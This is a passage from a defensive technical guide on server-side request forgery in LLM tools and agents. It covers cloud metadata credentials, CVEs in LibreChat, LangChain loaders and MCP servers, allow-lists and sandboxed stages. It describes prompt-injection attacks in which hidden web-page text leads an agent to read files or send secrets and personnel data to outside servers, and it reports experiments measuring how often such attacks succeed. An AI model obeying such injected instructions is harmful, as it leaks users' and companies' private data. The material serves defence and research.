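IMDSv2 also has a limit of this kind, though a higher one. The caller must be able to send a PUT, set headers, read the reply and put part of it into a second request. A tool that sends only GET requests can't do this, even through a redirect, because a redirect can't turn a GET into a PUT. A general-purpose API tool may well be able to, because whoever writes the OpenAPI description can choose the method and often the headers. The application also puts each reply into the model's next prompt, where the model can use it in another call.

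The table assumes that the tool runs directly on the cloud machine, where the hop limit has no effect, and that it does no address checks of its own.

| What an attacker can choose | Azure and Google Cloud | AWS, token optional | AWS, token required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The URL | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| The URL and headers | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| The URL, headers and method, with use of the replies | Answers | Answers | Answers |

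AWS reports that its design protects against the vast majority of SSRF flaws. It based this on its own analysis of flaws known in 2019, when few programs could read a reply and compose the next request from it. The claim may still be true of web applications in general, but it is weak evidence that the design protects against model tools that can choose any HTTP method.

Developers can limit the model's control over a request by having the tool's code fix the method for each operation, build the headers, and attach a key only when the request goes to the host that key belongs to. If users must be able to name a header, the code can at least reject the few header names that metadata endpoints require.

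Azure now has a protection that does not depend on what the caller writes. Microsoft announced its general availability in *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* (Shaik, 2025), in the same month as the custom GPT disclosure, and listed SSRF as its first target. According to Microsoft's documentation, the metadata service shares a secret with an agent program on the machine. The agent intercepts each metadata request, identifies the process that sent it, checks that process against an allow-list, and adds a signature that the caller cannot forge.

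Shaik describes access as locked down by default, while the documentation says the metadata service is open to all users by default. These statements are compatible because the service refuses any request that bypasses the agent, but until an operator writes a stricter list, the agent signs requests for every process on the machine, including a fetch tool under an attacker's influence. Even a strict list has to include programs that need credentials for their own work. If one of those programs also runs the model's tools, the agent can't distinguish the two uses, and the program is a confused deputy again. The list helps only if the tools run in a separate process or under a separate user account.

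### LibreChat's defaults

LibreChat also has a feature called Actions that works much like OpenAI's. GCVE's *CVE-2025-66201* (2025) describes a flaw in versions before 0.8.1-rc2, the release that fixed it. A logged-in user could supply a specially written OpenAPI description and have the model use it, which made LibreChat's server contact addresses that only the server could reach. The record gives cloud metadata services as an example and warns that an attacker might be able to impersonate the server.

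Less than six weeks later, GCVE's *CVE-2025-69222* (2026) listed 0.8.1-rc2 itself as vulnerable. This time, an action with an ordinary description could call any internal service, because the default configuration did not restrict destinations. The entry's example is the RAG API, a component for searching users' documents that LibreChat's standard Docker setup runs alongside the main application. Actions also supported various methods and custom headers, which puts them near the bottom of the table above.

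The first record classifies its flaw partly as improper input validation, and the second as a missing restriction. A developer can fix a validation error by handling one more kind of bad input, but that does not help when the software treats an internal address as valid input.

GCVE's text lists 0.8.1-rc2 as both the vulnerable and the repaired version, apparently by mistake. The *SBA Security Advisory* from SBA Research, the Vienna institute whose researchers found the flaw, lists the repaired version as 0.8.2-rc2. It also advises administrators to set `allowedDomains` and include a protocol and port in every entry, because a bare domain allows all protocols and ports. Strictly, an empty allow-list permits nothing, but LibreChat applies no allow-list if none is configured. Its current default is to block internal destinations and permit every public site. This guards against requests to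 internal services but doesn't prevent exfiltration to public sites.

The fix in 0.8.2-rc2 checked only host names. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-31945* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, a name that resolved to a private address still passed, so the RAG API and metadata endpoints remained reachable until 0.8.3-rc1. That release did not protect another feature, where users enter the address of their own model provider, and OSV's *CVE-2026-54033* (2026) recorded the same omission there. The developers fixed it in 0.8.4-rc1. By then LibreChat had disclosed four such flaws in about seven months.

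### Which remedy works when the others fail

For cloud credentials, the remedies can be ranked by what each one still prevents after the rest have failed.

1. **No role on the machine.** The metadata endpoint has no credentials to return, so an attacker who gets past every other check still leaves without any. The endpoint may hold other secrets, such as passwords that somebody put in a startup script or custom metadata, and those need removing too. If the application needs cloud access, its operator can move the model's tools to a second machine that has none.
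2. **A narrow role.** The attacker obtains credentials, but they permit only what the role permits. A role that can read one storage bucket exposes that bucket and leaves the rest of the account alone.
3. **A network block.** A firewall rule on the machine can stop the tool's process from reaching the metadata endpoint, however badly the tool's own code behaves. AWS also lets operators switch the endpoint off altogether. Either change can break software that relies on the endpoint, so the operator needs to find out first which programs use it.
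4. **A hop limit of 1.** With the session token compulsory, this keeps credentials from a tool in a container with its own network. It does nothing for a tool that runs directly on the machine or shares the machine's network.
5. **A check in the tool.** A correct check stops the request before it leaves. It has nothing behind it if the developer forgets a redirect, an address format or a second feature that sends requests.

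The narrow role ranks above the network block because the block can disappear without anyone noticing. Microsoft points out that if somebody disables or bypasses a firewall rule inside the machine, the metadata service accepts requests as before. A role's permissions still apply after an attacker has the credentials. There is a case for the opposite order, since a working block prevents the theft rather than only reducing the loss.

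The order of defenses changes for other internal services. Removing the role does not protect a database that requires no password, and the hop limit applies only to the metadata service. The network block and a database password come first, and the check in the tool matters more. That check is often the only barrier to services on loopback, because requests to them never cross a network where a separate firewall could inspect them.

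## Crawlers, sitemap parsers and other tools that take addresses from what they fetch

A tool call may name a single URL, but the software that carries it out can request hundreds more. A crawler, for instance, starts at one page and follows its links. Each link is a derived address, meaning a URL that software takes from content it has fetched. Redirects, sitemap entries and the addresses in an API's description are also derived addresses. The third condition for an allow-list is that every request goes through the check, and derived addresses are easy to miss because no user or model wrote them and they don't appear in any tool call.

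### Who chooses the next request

Suppose a company administrator approves `https://news.supplier.example/` as the starting point for a crawl. The supplier still decides what its pages link to. It can add a link to an address inside the company's network, which the supplier cannot reach but the crawler might be able to. If the crawler follows that link, the supplier has chosen the company's next request, and whoever controls the linked page can choose the one after that. Anyone who can post a comment on the supplier's site, edit a shared page or break into its publishing system can also add such links.

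Many crawlers therefore follow only links that stay on the starting site. This rule is convenient because it needs no list, but it depends entirely on the starting address. If a user or a model can submit that address, they can start at an internal page, and the rule then allows everything else on the same host.

The rule also treats everyone who shares a host as one site. The crawler documentation for LangChain, an open-source library for building applications around language models, warns about this. In its example, Alice's and Bob's sites are under different paths on the same host, and a malicious link on Alice's site makes the crawler send a request to Bob's. The documentation says that staying on one domain reduces the risk of SSRF but does not eliminate it.

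### Sitemaps and document loaders

A sitemap is a file in which a site's owner lists its pages for crawlers. A large site may split the list over several files and publish a sitemap index, which lists the other sitemaps. Software that reads an index has to fetch each of these nested sitemaps to find the pages, so an index produces two sets of derived addresses, one for the nested sitemaps and one for the pages.

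A document loader fetches pages and converts them to text. LangChain's SitemapLoader does this for a whole site. It reads the sitemap, requests the pages and returns one document for each, with the page's address as its source. The application usually stores the documents in a search index. When a user asks a question, the application looks up relevant passages and puts them in the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

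The crawl may run overnight, long before anyone asks a question. If the loader fetches an internal page by mistake, the page's text can stay in the index and be retrieved later for a user's question. Upgrading the loader doesn't remove the text. An operator can search the index for documents with an internal source address, but this misses pages that the loader reached through a redirect, because SitemapLoader records the address listed in the sitemap, not the address it was redirected to.

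### Sitemap entries without a filter

Palo Alto Networks found the first of five SSRF flaws in LangChain's loaders, CVE-2023-46229, on 13 October 2023. SitemapLoader's parsing code collected the addresses listed in a sitemap and passed them to a function that requested each one without checking where it pointed. A developer could supply a list of permitted URL patterns, but the loader did not require one and offered no other restriction.

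*Sitemap specify default filter url (#11925)* (Yurtsev and Gruevski, 2023) added a setting called `restrict_to_same_domain`, on by default, which makes the loader skip any page whose scheme and host don't match those of the starting sitemap. LangChain released the fix in version 0.0.317. The setting does not apply to local sitemap files, which have no domain to compare, so an application that lets users upload sitemaps needs its own filter.

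Legitimate sitemaps can also fail the check. LangChain's own tests had used a sitemap on `langchain.readthedocs.io` and expected pages from `api.python.langchain.com`, so the fix also switched the tests to a sitemap on the second host. The loader skips mismatched pages without reporting an error. A developer who finds most of a site missing may well turn the check off.

NVD's *CVE-2023-46229 Detail* (2023) places this flaw in `recursive_url_loader.py`, LangChain's link-following crawler, whereas Palo Alto Networks describes it in SitemapLoader. The NVD entry links to both the sitemap fix and the change that added the warning about Alice and Bob to the crawler. A team that used only SitemapLoader could have read NVD's description and concluded that the flaw did not affect them.

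### Links that only looked internal

The link-following crawler, RecursiveUrlLoader, had a `prevent_outside` setting, also on by default, that was meant to keep the crawl on the starting site. NVD's *CVE-2024-0243 Detail* (2024) describes a crawl that started at `https://example.com` and still downloaded a file from `https://example.completely.different`. The entry does not explain why the setting failed, but the second address begins with the whole of the first, so the crawler had apparently compared prefixes, as in the matching errors described earlier.

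GitLab's advisory *CVE-2024-0243* (2024) lists every version before 0.1.0 as vulnerable. So version 0.0.317, which according to NVD fixed the first flaw, still let this crawler leave its starting site.

GitLab rates the crawler flaw 8.1 out of 10, while INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0243* (2024) gives it 3.7. The harm depends on what the crawler's machine can reach and who sees the output, so operators should judge the flaw by their own deployment.

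The crawler in LangChain's JavaScript version had the same flaw two years later. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-26019* (2026), its `preventOutside` setting tested whether a link started with the text of the starting URL, and the crawler did not check for internal addresses. When turned on, the setting would have blocked a link that gave an internal IP address directly. But someone who owned a lookalike domain could pass the test, then point the domain at an internal address or redirect the crawler to one. Version 1.1.14 fixed both flaws for addresses that the crawler found in links.

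Redirects could still bypass the check, because the loader validated only the first URL and then let the HTTP library follow redirects automatically (NVD, *CVE-2026-27795 Detail*). OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-27795* (2026) tells users to upgrade to 1.1.18, which turns off automatic redirects, validates each new target before requesting it and limits how many redirects it will follow. NVD's description lists the vulnerable versions as those before 1.1.8, which seems to be missing a digit. A team on 1.1.14 that relied on that description would think its version was already fixed.

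### Nested sitemaps outside the rule

The fifth flaw, CVE-2026-72848, is in SitemapLoader again. The 2023 fix put the same-domain check in the loop that reads page entries. VulnCheck's *langchain-community SitemapLoader Does Not Apply restrict_to_same_domain to Nested Sitemap Index Entries* reports that the loop for nested sitemaps fetches each address without checking its domain or whether it is internal. The flaw affects every version of `langchain-community`, the package that contains the loader, up to 0.4.2.

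A developer's own allow-list has the same gap. In LangChain's published source code, the loader applies the permitted URL patterns only to page entries, so even a strict list doesn't protect against a nested sitemap.

Suppose the company loads its supplier's site from `https://news.supplier.example/sitemap.xml`, with the same-domain rule on, and someone has tampered with that file. The file is an index with two entries. One points to `pages.xml` on the supplier's site, which lists two pages. The other points to 10.0.0.7, the address of the company's payroll server.

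| Derived address | Type | Faulty loader | Corrected loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://news.supplier.example/pages.xml` | Nested sitemap | Fetches it unchecked | Checks it, then fetches it |
| `https://news.supplier.example/2026/delays` | Page | Checks it, then fetches it | Checks it, then fetches it |
| `https://partner.example/offers` | Page | Checks it and skips it | Checks it and skips it |
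| `http://10.0.0.7/` | Nested sitemap | Fetches it unchecked | Refuses it before connecting |

Both loaders return one document, the page about delays, so a developer who tested only the output would not notice that the faulty loader had contacted the payroll server.

VulnCheck also states that the fetched content appears in the loader's documents, which would disclose internal replies to the caller. The published code supports this only in part. When the loader fetches a nested sitemap, it searches the reply for further entries and discards the rest. From each page entry it keeps at most the address, the date of the last change, the update frequency and the priority, and only if the page is on the starting domain. An ordinary payroll page contains no such entries, so none of its text would reach the documents.

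VulnCheck rated the severity at 7.7, assuming a serious loss of confidentiality, which seems too pessimistic for this code. It also assumed no effect on the internal system's data, which may understate the risk because some internal services act on any GET request they receive. An attacker might also learn from a delay or a failed crawl whether anything answered at an address.

### Whether a fix exists

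LangChain has not released a fixed version. NVD's *CVE-2026-72848 Detail* labels the flaw "Unsupported When Assigned", meaning the product was already out of support when the flaw received its number. OSV's *CVE-2026-72848* (2026) lists 0.4.2 as the last affected version and no fixed version. LangChain's package page (2026) lists 0.4.2, from May, as the latest release and carries a warning that the company is winding the package down. LangChain's reference page for the loader still states that, by default, the loader loads only URLs from the sitemap's own domain.

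In the LangChain forum thread *Langchain-community sunset*, Aashishkumar-07 asked whether users now had to fix bugs in their own copies. Another user replied that, for the moment, local copies were the only way. This flaw needs only a small change. A developer can add the missing checks before the loader fetches a nested sitemap, or replace the loader with a maintained one.

An operator who can do neither should at least run the loader where it can't reach anything internal. LangChain's documentation has advised since 2023 that crawlers should generally not have network access to internal servers. Operators who followed that advice protected their internal servers from all five flaws, including the one that nobody has fixed.

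### Limits on depth and repetition

A crawler also needs a stopping condition. A sitemap index can list itself, accidentally or maliciously. Before version 0.2.5, SitemapLoader would then fetch the same file repeatedly until Python reached its limit on nested function calls and crashed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2561* (2026) classifies this as denial of service because the repeated requests also tie up the server's connections. The entry appeared in July 2026, about two years after LangChain released the fixed version.

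The current code has a `max_depth` setting, 10 by default, that limits how many levels of nested indexes the parser follows. An index that lists itself once now causes eleven requests, one for the original and ten for the repeats.

This prevents the crash but doesn't limit the total number of requests. The loader keeps no record of what it has already fetched, so if an index lists itself *k* times, each fetch of it leads to *k* more. The number of extra requests is *k* + *k*² + … + *k*¹⁰, which is 2,046 for two self-references and about 11 billion for ten.

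A record of visited addresses would stop this loop, but a hostile server can generate a new address each time by changing a number in the query. The crawler also needs a fixed limit on the number of addresses it visits during the whole job. Trafilatura, another open-source tool for collecting web text, has separate maximums for links and for sitemaps. Limits on time and on the size of each reply are also useful, because a single endless page can occupy a crawler indefinitely.

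A depth limit can't replace the check on destinations. Setting `max_depth` to 1 doesn't work around CVE-2026-72848, because the loader in the published code fetches a nested sitemap first and applies the limit only when it starts to read the reply. The request therefore still reaches the internal server. Setting `max_depth` to 0 prevents nested requests, but the loader then returns no pages.

### Addresses in API descriptions

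Some derived addresses come from documents that look more like configuration than web content. An OpenAPI description, the format behind custom GPT Actions and LibreChat's Actions, specifies where a tool sends its requests. Its `servers` field gives the API's base address, but individual operations can override it. The description can also include a separate address for issuing login tokens, and refer to parts of itself in other files, which the software then has to fetch. An administrator who reads only the top-level `servers` entry may therefore miss the other addresses. One of LibreChat's flaws could be exploited through such a description.

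The simplest protection is to take the host from the operator's settings and use the API description only for paths and parameters. Software that must accept hosts from a description should check the final URL of each request just before sending it. Checking the description when the administrator first imports it can catch mistakes early, but some software later reloads the description from its publisher, who may have changed the addresses.

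### Sign-in discovery for MCP servers

The Model Context Protocol's login process uses a chain of derived addresses, which starts when a client contacts an MCP server that requires a login.

1. The server refuses the request and can include the URL of a metadata document in its reply.
2. The client fetches that document, which lists one or more authorization servers, the services that handle logins.
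3. The client fetches the metadata of an authorization server. This gives more URLs, including the page where the user grants access and the endpoint where the client obtains its token.

According to the Model Context Protocol security guidance, a malicious server can put an internal address in any of these fields. The client can't skip discovery to avoid this, because the protocol's authorization specification requires it to use the server's metadata to find the login service.

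The chain can do more harm than an ordinary crawl. The client sends a POST request to the token endpoint. If that endpoint is at an internal address, the request could change data or trigger an action. If the client then reports an error to the MCP server, the message may include part of an internal service's reply.

The guidance requires server-side clients to consider these risks and apply suitable protections, but it only recommends specific measures. Clients should use HTTPS, refuse internal address ranges and apply the same rules to every redirect. Operators should consider sending discovery requests through an egress proxy, a program that all outgoing requests must pass through and that can refuse them. To guard against DNS rebinding, it also suggests that clients connect using the DNS answer they already checked.

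Some software has apparently lacked these protections. Vulners' *Spring AI MCP Security*, a listing in a vulnerability database, reports that a security framework for MCP fetched discovery URLs without checking whether they were internal. The order of the checks also matters. A client may verify that a metadata document belongs to the MCP server it contacted, but a check made after the document is fetched can't stop the request.

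*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six changes to authorization in a new version of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026. None of the changes, as described there, restricts where discovery requests may go. They include clearer instructions for finding the login service and a required check of the issuer's name when a login response contains one. The issuer check stops a client from accepting one service's response as another's, but it happens after discovery.

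Besides refusing internal ranges, a company that uses only three known MCP servers can record each server's login addresses when it approves the server, then permit only those. If a server changes its login provider, logins will fail until somebody reviews the new address. That is inconvenient, but it gives the company a chance to notice an unexpected change.

### Where the check has to sit

In LangChain's sitemap loader, the check was in the code that reads addresses, and the code that sends requests would request any address it was given. Each new way of finding an address therefore needed its own copy of the check. The developers included one for pages but forgot to do so for nested sitemaps. Copying the check into the loop that handles nested sitemaps would fix that flaw, but the next developer to add a source of addresses would have to remember to copy it too.

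The check belongs in a single function that handles all of the program's network requests. SitemapLoader fetches the starting sitemap through one function and everything else through another, so both would have to call this shared function, which would run the full seven-step check on every URL and every redirect. Each crawl would pass the function its allow-list at the start, and a crawl without a list would be unable to fetch anything. Forgetting to set the list would then cause a visible failure instead of silently removing the restriction.

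Developers can test this by setting up a harmless server that is not on the list and putting its address everywhere the software might find one: a link, a page entry, a nested sitemap, a redirect, an API description and a login document. The test passes if the server's log stays empty. They need to check the log because, as in the payroll example, a loader can contact a forbidden server and still return the right documents. An automatic code review can also reject any new file that uses an HTTP library directly.

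Neither measure covers a library that has its own HTTP client, as LangChain's loaders do. Such a library never calls the company's checking function, and the company may not want to maintain a modified copy of the library. The library's requests need a check outside the program, at a point that all of the program's traffic has to pass through.

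## Chained prompts and autonomous agents

In the crawler flaws, ordinary code took an address from a document and requested it, with no model involved. An autonomous agent is a model that keeps calling tools until it marks a task as finished, and it writes many of the addresses itself. Developers also chain prompts, feeding the output of one model step into the next, so a sentence on a web page can influence a tool call several steps later. The fourth condition for an allow-list is that nothing the model reads or writes can alter or bypass the check.

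### Where an internal address comes from

Suppose the company's assistant calls `fetch_page` with the address 10.0.0.7, the payroll server. There are three likely explanations.

- **A user asked for it.** An employee typed the address, perhaps hoping to see other people's salaries.
- **A page suggested it.** The employee asked for a summary of a supplier's page, and text on the page told the model to look up that address too.
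- **The agent proposed it.** The employee asked why an invoice was unpaid. The agent found 10.0.0.7 in an error log and tried it because the answer might be there. No attacker was involved.

A filter on the user's prompt can detect an address only if the employee typed it. It misses an address that a page supplies later, as tool output, after an ordinary request for a summary, and one that the agent proposes after an ordinary question about an invoice.

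Users may not know that the model has read a page. Many assistants fetch a preview of any URL mentioned in a conversation and add its title and description to the prompt. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack through this text "implicit prompt injection" because the user neither requested nor saw the text.

Filtering everything the model reads would still not be enough, because models don't always copy what they read into tool calls unchanged. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent pass on a URL with a malicious value in place of a project number. The agent replaced the value with an ordinary number. That helped the defender, but it also means a filter can't determine from the input which URL the model will write.

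The seven-step check described earlier handles all three cases the same way because it examines the finished address, regardless of where that address came from.

### A tool that checked only for a URL

Markdownify MCP is an open-source MCP server that converts web pages and other files to Markdown, a simple text format. Its web page tool took a URL from the model. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the code and points out that it checked only that the URL was not empty. The server would therefore fetch internal addresses as well as public websites.

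GCVE (2025) records this flaw as CVE-2025-5276 and lists two more tools with the same problem, one for Bing searches and one for YouTube pages. Snyk's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025) includes a demonstration by the security company that found the flaw. In it, hidden text on a web page directed the model to read a file on the server with one tool and send the contents to an outside address with another. A separate flaw let the file-reading tool open any file on the machine, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025).

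The developer then limited the web page tool to `http` and `https` URLs and made it refuse private IP addresses. But the new code checked only the host as written in the URL, so a name that resolved to a private address could still pass, as could a redirect to an internal server. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-65512* (2025) recorded both bypasses that December.

The records differ on which versions are safe. Snyk's *mcp-markdownify-server@1.0.0 vulnerabilities* lists the bypass in every version and no fixed version. GCVE lists the original flaw in versions before 1.0.0, and INCIBE lists the bypasses only up to version 0.0.2, so a team on 1.0.0 that checked only those two records could reasonably think it was protected.

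The last request in the demonstration went to a public address, so an allow-list would have refused it but this repair would not.

### A search of almost 40,000 servers

Sun and colleagues built VIPER-MCP to find flaws of this kind automatically. They looked for three types of taint-style vulnerability, in which untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation without an adequate check. These were SSRF, command injection (the input runs as a command on the server) and path traversal (the input leads to a file outside the permitted folder).

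In the first phase, the system analyses a server's source code, tracing each tool argument to functions that send requests, run commands or open files. It reports any path without a suitable check and identifies the tool it belongs to. In the second phase, it connects a live agent to the running server and writes prompts intended to make the agent use that tool with a harmful argument. Monitoring code inside the server records how far the argument gets, and the system revises the prompt after each failure. Sun and colleagues counted a flaw as confirmed only when the prompt produced an observable effect.

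They scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE identifiers when they wrote the paper. They don't give the share of SSRF among all 106, but an appendix classifies the flaws with identifiers. Eight of its 66 entries are SSRF and one combines SSRF with path traversal, about one in seven in total. Shi and colleagues found a smaller share of SSRF, three of 53, in a separate collection of published MCP server flaws.

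The 106 flaws are a minimum, because VIPER-MCP handles only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript and can test only servers it can start. It also missed ten in a trial on 130 servers with known flaws. That result overstates how well it detects flaws, because VIPER-MCP had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of those servers. If it found all of those again, it missed ten of the other 63, or about 16 per cent.

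Command injection, which accounts for 34 of the 66 entries, can bypass a URL check in the tool's code. An attacker who can run commands on a server can send requests with any program installed there. An agent that is allowed to write and run its own code can do the same without exploiting any flaw. If it can also edit the file that holds the allow-list, it can add an entry. The list and the software that enforces it therefore have to be kept where the agent cannot change or bypass them, for example in a proxy on another machine.

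### A chain of permitted calls

An agent can also cause harm even if it contacts only approved addresses. Suppose the company's assistant handles deliveries and answers staff questions, and its allow-list covers the addresses it needs for both jobs.

| Step | What the agent does | Destination | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a delivery note | `files.supplier.example` | Yes |
| 2 | Looks up an employee | The company's personnel service | Yes, for staff questions |
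| 3 | Posts a reply about the delivery | `portal.supplier.example` | Yes |

Suppose someone has tampered with a delivery note, and its text leads the model to include an employee's details in its reply to the supplier. Each call uses an approved tool to reach an approved address. One administrator approved the personnel service with staff questions in mind, and another approved the portal with deliveries in mind. Neither authorised sending personnel records to a supplier, but the allow-list cannot express that restriction.

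Lan and colleagues call the agent in such attacks a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it can't reliably distinguish its user's intentions from instructions in a document.

### Rules about destinations and rules about data

A destination rule depends only on the address of the current request, while a data-flow rule also depends on what the model has already read. A data-flow rule can therefore allow a reply to a supplier before the model looks up personnel records and block the same reply afterwards.

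One simple way to write such a rule is to label each source of data. Let *L* be the set of labels on everything the model has read so far, and let *A*(*d*) be the set of labels that destination *d* may receive. The software permits a request to *d* only if *d* is on the allow-list and every label in *L* is in *A*(*d*).

In the example, the supplier's portal is allowed to receive data labelled "supplier", so *A*(portal) = {supplier}. After step 1, *L* = {supplier}, and the agent may post a reply. After step 2, *L* = {supplier, personnel}. The portal isn't allowed to receive personnel data, so the software refuses step 3. The software doesn't examine the wording of the reply, so the check works even if the model rephrases a secret or splits it over several messages.

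That rule protects confidential data. Lan and colleagues propose a rule about trust, adapted from a technique called taint tracking. The software would mark text from a URL as tainted when it arrives, and any tool argument influenced by that text would inherit the mark. When a tainted argument reached a sensitive operation, such as a network request, the software could block the operation, ask the user or record it. In the example, this could stop the agent at step 2, since the delivery note prompted the personnel lookup. They outlined the idea but did not build or test it.

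Both rules are hard to apply in practice because a model processes its whole prompt together, so the software around it can't easily tell which passage influenced a tool-call argument. The safe assumption is that every passage did. But then an assistant that had read a web page could not follow a link on it, and one personnel lookup would stop it from replying to suppliers for the rest of the session. Users would soon ask the administrator to relax the rules.

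### Splitting the task

Developers can avoid much of this by dividing a task into stages, each with its own model session and permissions. Every stage starts with no labels and reads only what it needs.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux tool that enforces a separation between the stages of an agent's work. It addresses what the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A single sandbox around the whole agent can't prevent this combination, because legitimate work often needs all three. Wang and Zheng therefore put the stage that reads untrusted content in a sandbox with no network, and keep that content away from the stage that has network access.

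For the delivery note, the division could work as follows.

1. The reading stage receives the note. It can't use the network or open other files. It returns an order number and a delivery date.
2. Ordinary code checks that the order number has eight digits and that the date is valid. It discards everything else.
3. The replying stage receives those two values. It can reach the supplier's portal, but it has no access to the note or the personnel service.

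If the note contains a malicious instruction, the model in the reading stage may follow it, but that model has no connections and no private data to send. A separate job handles staff questions, and it can reach the personnel service but nothing outside the company.

Sandlock runs each stage as a separate group of processes and passes data to the next stage through a pipe, a one-way channel between programs. The operating system's kernel enforces most of the fixed limits, and a supervising process outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on the request. The supervisor can also withdraw network access partway through a job, for instance after a program has installed its components and before it runs untrusted code. The model cannot restore that access through anything it writes in its answer.

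Sandlock adds about five milliseconds to a program's startup, so a developer can practically create a new sandbox for every tool call. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of what it should permit or refuse, including one in which a stage tried to read a folder reserved for another, and all ten gave the intended result. These checks confirm that the rules work in ordinary use, but none included an attacker trying to break out.

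Wang and Zheng name two limits of the approach. First, Sandlock controls what each stage can do but not what data it passes on, so a compromised stage can still mislead the next. In the delivery example, a malicious note could make the reading stage return the wrong order number. If that stage could return a free-text summary, it could pass on the malicious instruction itself. Narrow output formats reduce this risk. Second, developers have to choose a sensible division, because Sandlock will enforce even a bad one.

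If the reading stage uses a model hosted by another company, it has to contact that company's API. A program outside the sandbox can make that one connection and return the answer, so the stage itself can run without general network access. Some tasks are also hard to split into stages. An agent that researches a subject on the web has to read untrusted pages to decide which page to open next.

### Asking the model to observe the list

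Writing the rules in the prompt and relying on the model to follow them takes much less effort. Two experiments measured how well such instructions work.

Shi and colleagues tested whether better tool descriptions could protect vulnerable MCP servers. A model reads each tool's description before deciding whether and how to use it. Among 1,856 tools from 100 server projects, they found that only 7 per cent of the descriptions included any security guidance. Their system, SpellSmith, uses a tool's description and arguments to estimate which flaws it might have. It then rewrites the description to warn the model about them and to specify which requests to refuse. Before each call, it also prompts the model to reconsider the user's intent, the choice of tool and the arguments, a step the researchers call reflection.

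SpellSmith was tested on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with 792 attack prompts based on real flaws in 45 servers. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Tool description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61 | 2.19 |
| General warning about such flaws | 21.63 | 0.67 |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89 | 0.17 |
| Warning written by SpellSmith | 6.69 | 0.04 |

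With both measures, only one of the 792 prompts ever succeeded. Reflection accounted for most of the improvement. A warning about the wrong flaw worked almost as well as the correct one, so the detail in the warning may have made the model more cautious in general.

All 792 prompts were attacks, so a model that refused every request would have scored zero, and the results don't measure how many legitimate requests the warnings would block. The experiment also covered only attacks in the user's input, not instructions hidden in a fetched page. Shi and colleagues give no separate result for SSRF.

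Lan and colleagues tested hidden instructions on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, after placing a secret in its prompt. The user always asked the model to summarise a page, and the page contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside server. Across 480 runs, the researchers varied where on the page the instruction appeared, whether the page came through a redirect, and whether the instruction told the model to send the secret whole or in four pieces. The outside server received a request in 423 runs, or 88 per cent. In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the model's answer to the user looked harmless. In 120 further runs with ordinary pages, the model never contacted the server.

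They then compared defences, with 30 runs for each, on a version of the attack that had always succeeded.

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt forbidding instructions from web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
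| Allow-list of domains | 100% | 0% |

With the allow-list, the model still tried to send the secret in every run, and the software refused every request. The tags alone made no difference. The system prompt reduced the number of attempts, with or without the tags, but every remaining attempt succeeded. With only 30 runs per condition, the gap between 66.7 and 56.7 per cent could easily be due to chance.

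The result of zero was close to certain as long as the matching code worked, because the researchers deliberately chose a destination that was clearly outside the list. They acknowledge that an attacker could instead use an approved site. Their list also included `internal.ourcompany.com`, so an instruction to query that host would have passed the check, but the experiment measured only data sent outward.

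Lan and colleagues also tested a filter that blocked URLs containing random-looking values, such as keys. They report that the model made no attempts with this filter on, and suggest that it avoided such values because of the monitoring. That is hard to accept, since the filter ran after the model had written its call and the paper describes no way for the model to know about it. Something else in the set-up probably changed. This problem doesn't affect the allow-list result, where the number of attempts stayed the same.

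The two experiments used different models, attacks and instructions, so comparing their percentages doesn't show which prompt-level defence works better. GPT-4o may follow warnings better than a small model, and Lan and colleagues did not test a reflection step. Both models are also old now. Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better and use tools more reliably, but they tested only one model, which isn't enough to check this.

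Sun and colleagues tested five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, as the agent that used the tools. With GPT-5.4-mini writing the attack prompts, the system triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of the 130 vulnerable servers, depending on the agent. These agents had none of SpellSmith's warnings, so the result doesn't contradict Shi and colleagues. It does show the effect of persistence, because the system learned from each failed prompt and tried again. SpellSmith's rate of 0.04 per cent comes from a fixed set of prompts built on general jailbreak methods, and an attacker who could keep revising a prompt might succeed considerably more often.

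### The case for instructions as an additional layer

Prompt-level measures can still help alongside an enforced list, because a model might detect an unusual use of an approved destination, which a rule that checks only the destination can't do. In the delivery example, a model asked to reconsider its reply could detect that a supplier has no need for an employee's details, though it won't always do so.

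They are also quick to deploy. Shi and colleagues found that developers took an average of 37 days to repair an MCP server flaw after disclosure, and changed about 204 lines of code. Four of the 41 repairs they examined left the flaw exploitable. A company that uses someone else's server can change the description its model sees on the same day, without access to the server's code. Changing the description would be a reasonable stopgap for Markdownify, which has no fixed version according to Snyk, while the company looks for a replacement or moves the server to a network with nothing internal on it.

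Listing the permitted sites in an agent's prompt can also make an enforced list easier to work with. The agent makes fewer calls to sites the proxy will refuse, and it can explain to the user why a page is unavailable. The administrator should still record every refusal, because an attempt to reach an unfamiliar host may be an early sign that a page has manipulated the agent. In Lan and colleagues' control runs, the model never contacted the attacker's server without an injected instruction.

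The prompt should list the permitted public sites but not the internal addresses the model must avoid. Otherwise, an attacker who got the model to reveal its instructions would obtain a list of the company's internal services.

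## Where the list is enforced

A check in a tool's code misses requests from libraries with their own HTTP clients and from other programs an agent starts. Operators can also put the check in an egress proxy outside the agent's sandbox, a firewall that reads the start of each encrypted connection, or the resolver that looks up host names. All three are harder for an agent to bypass, but most can read less of each request.

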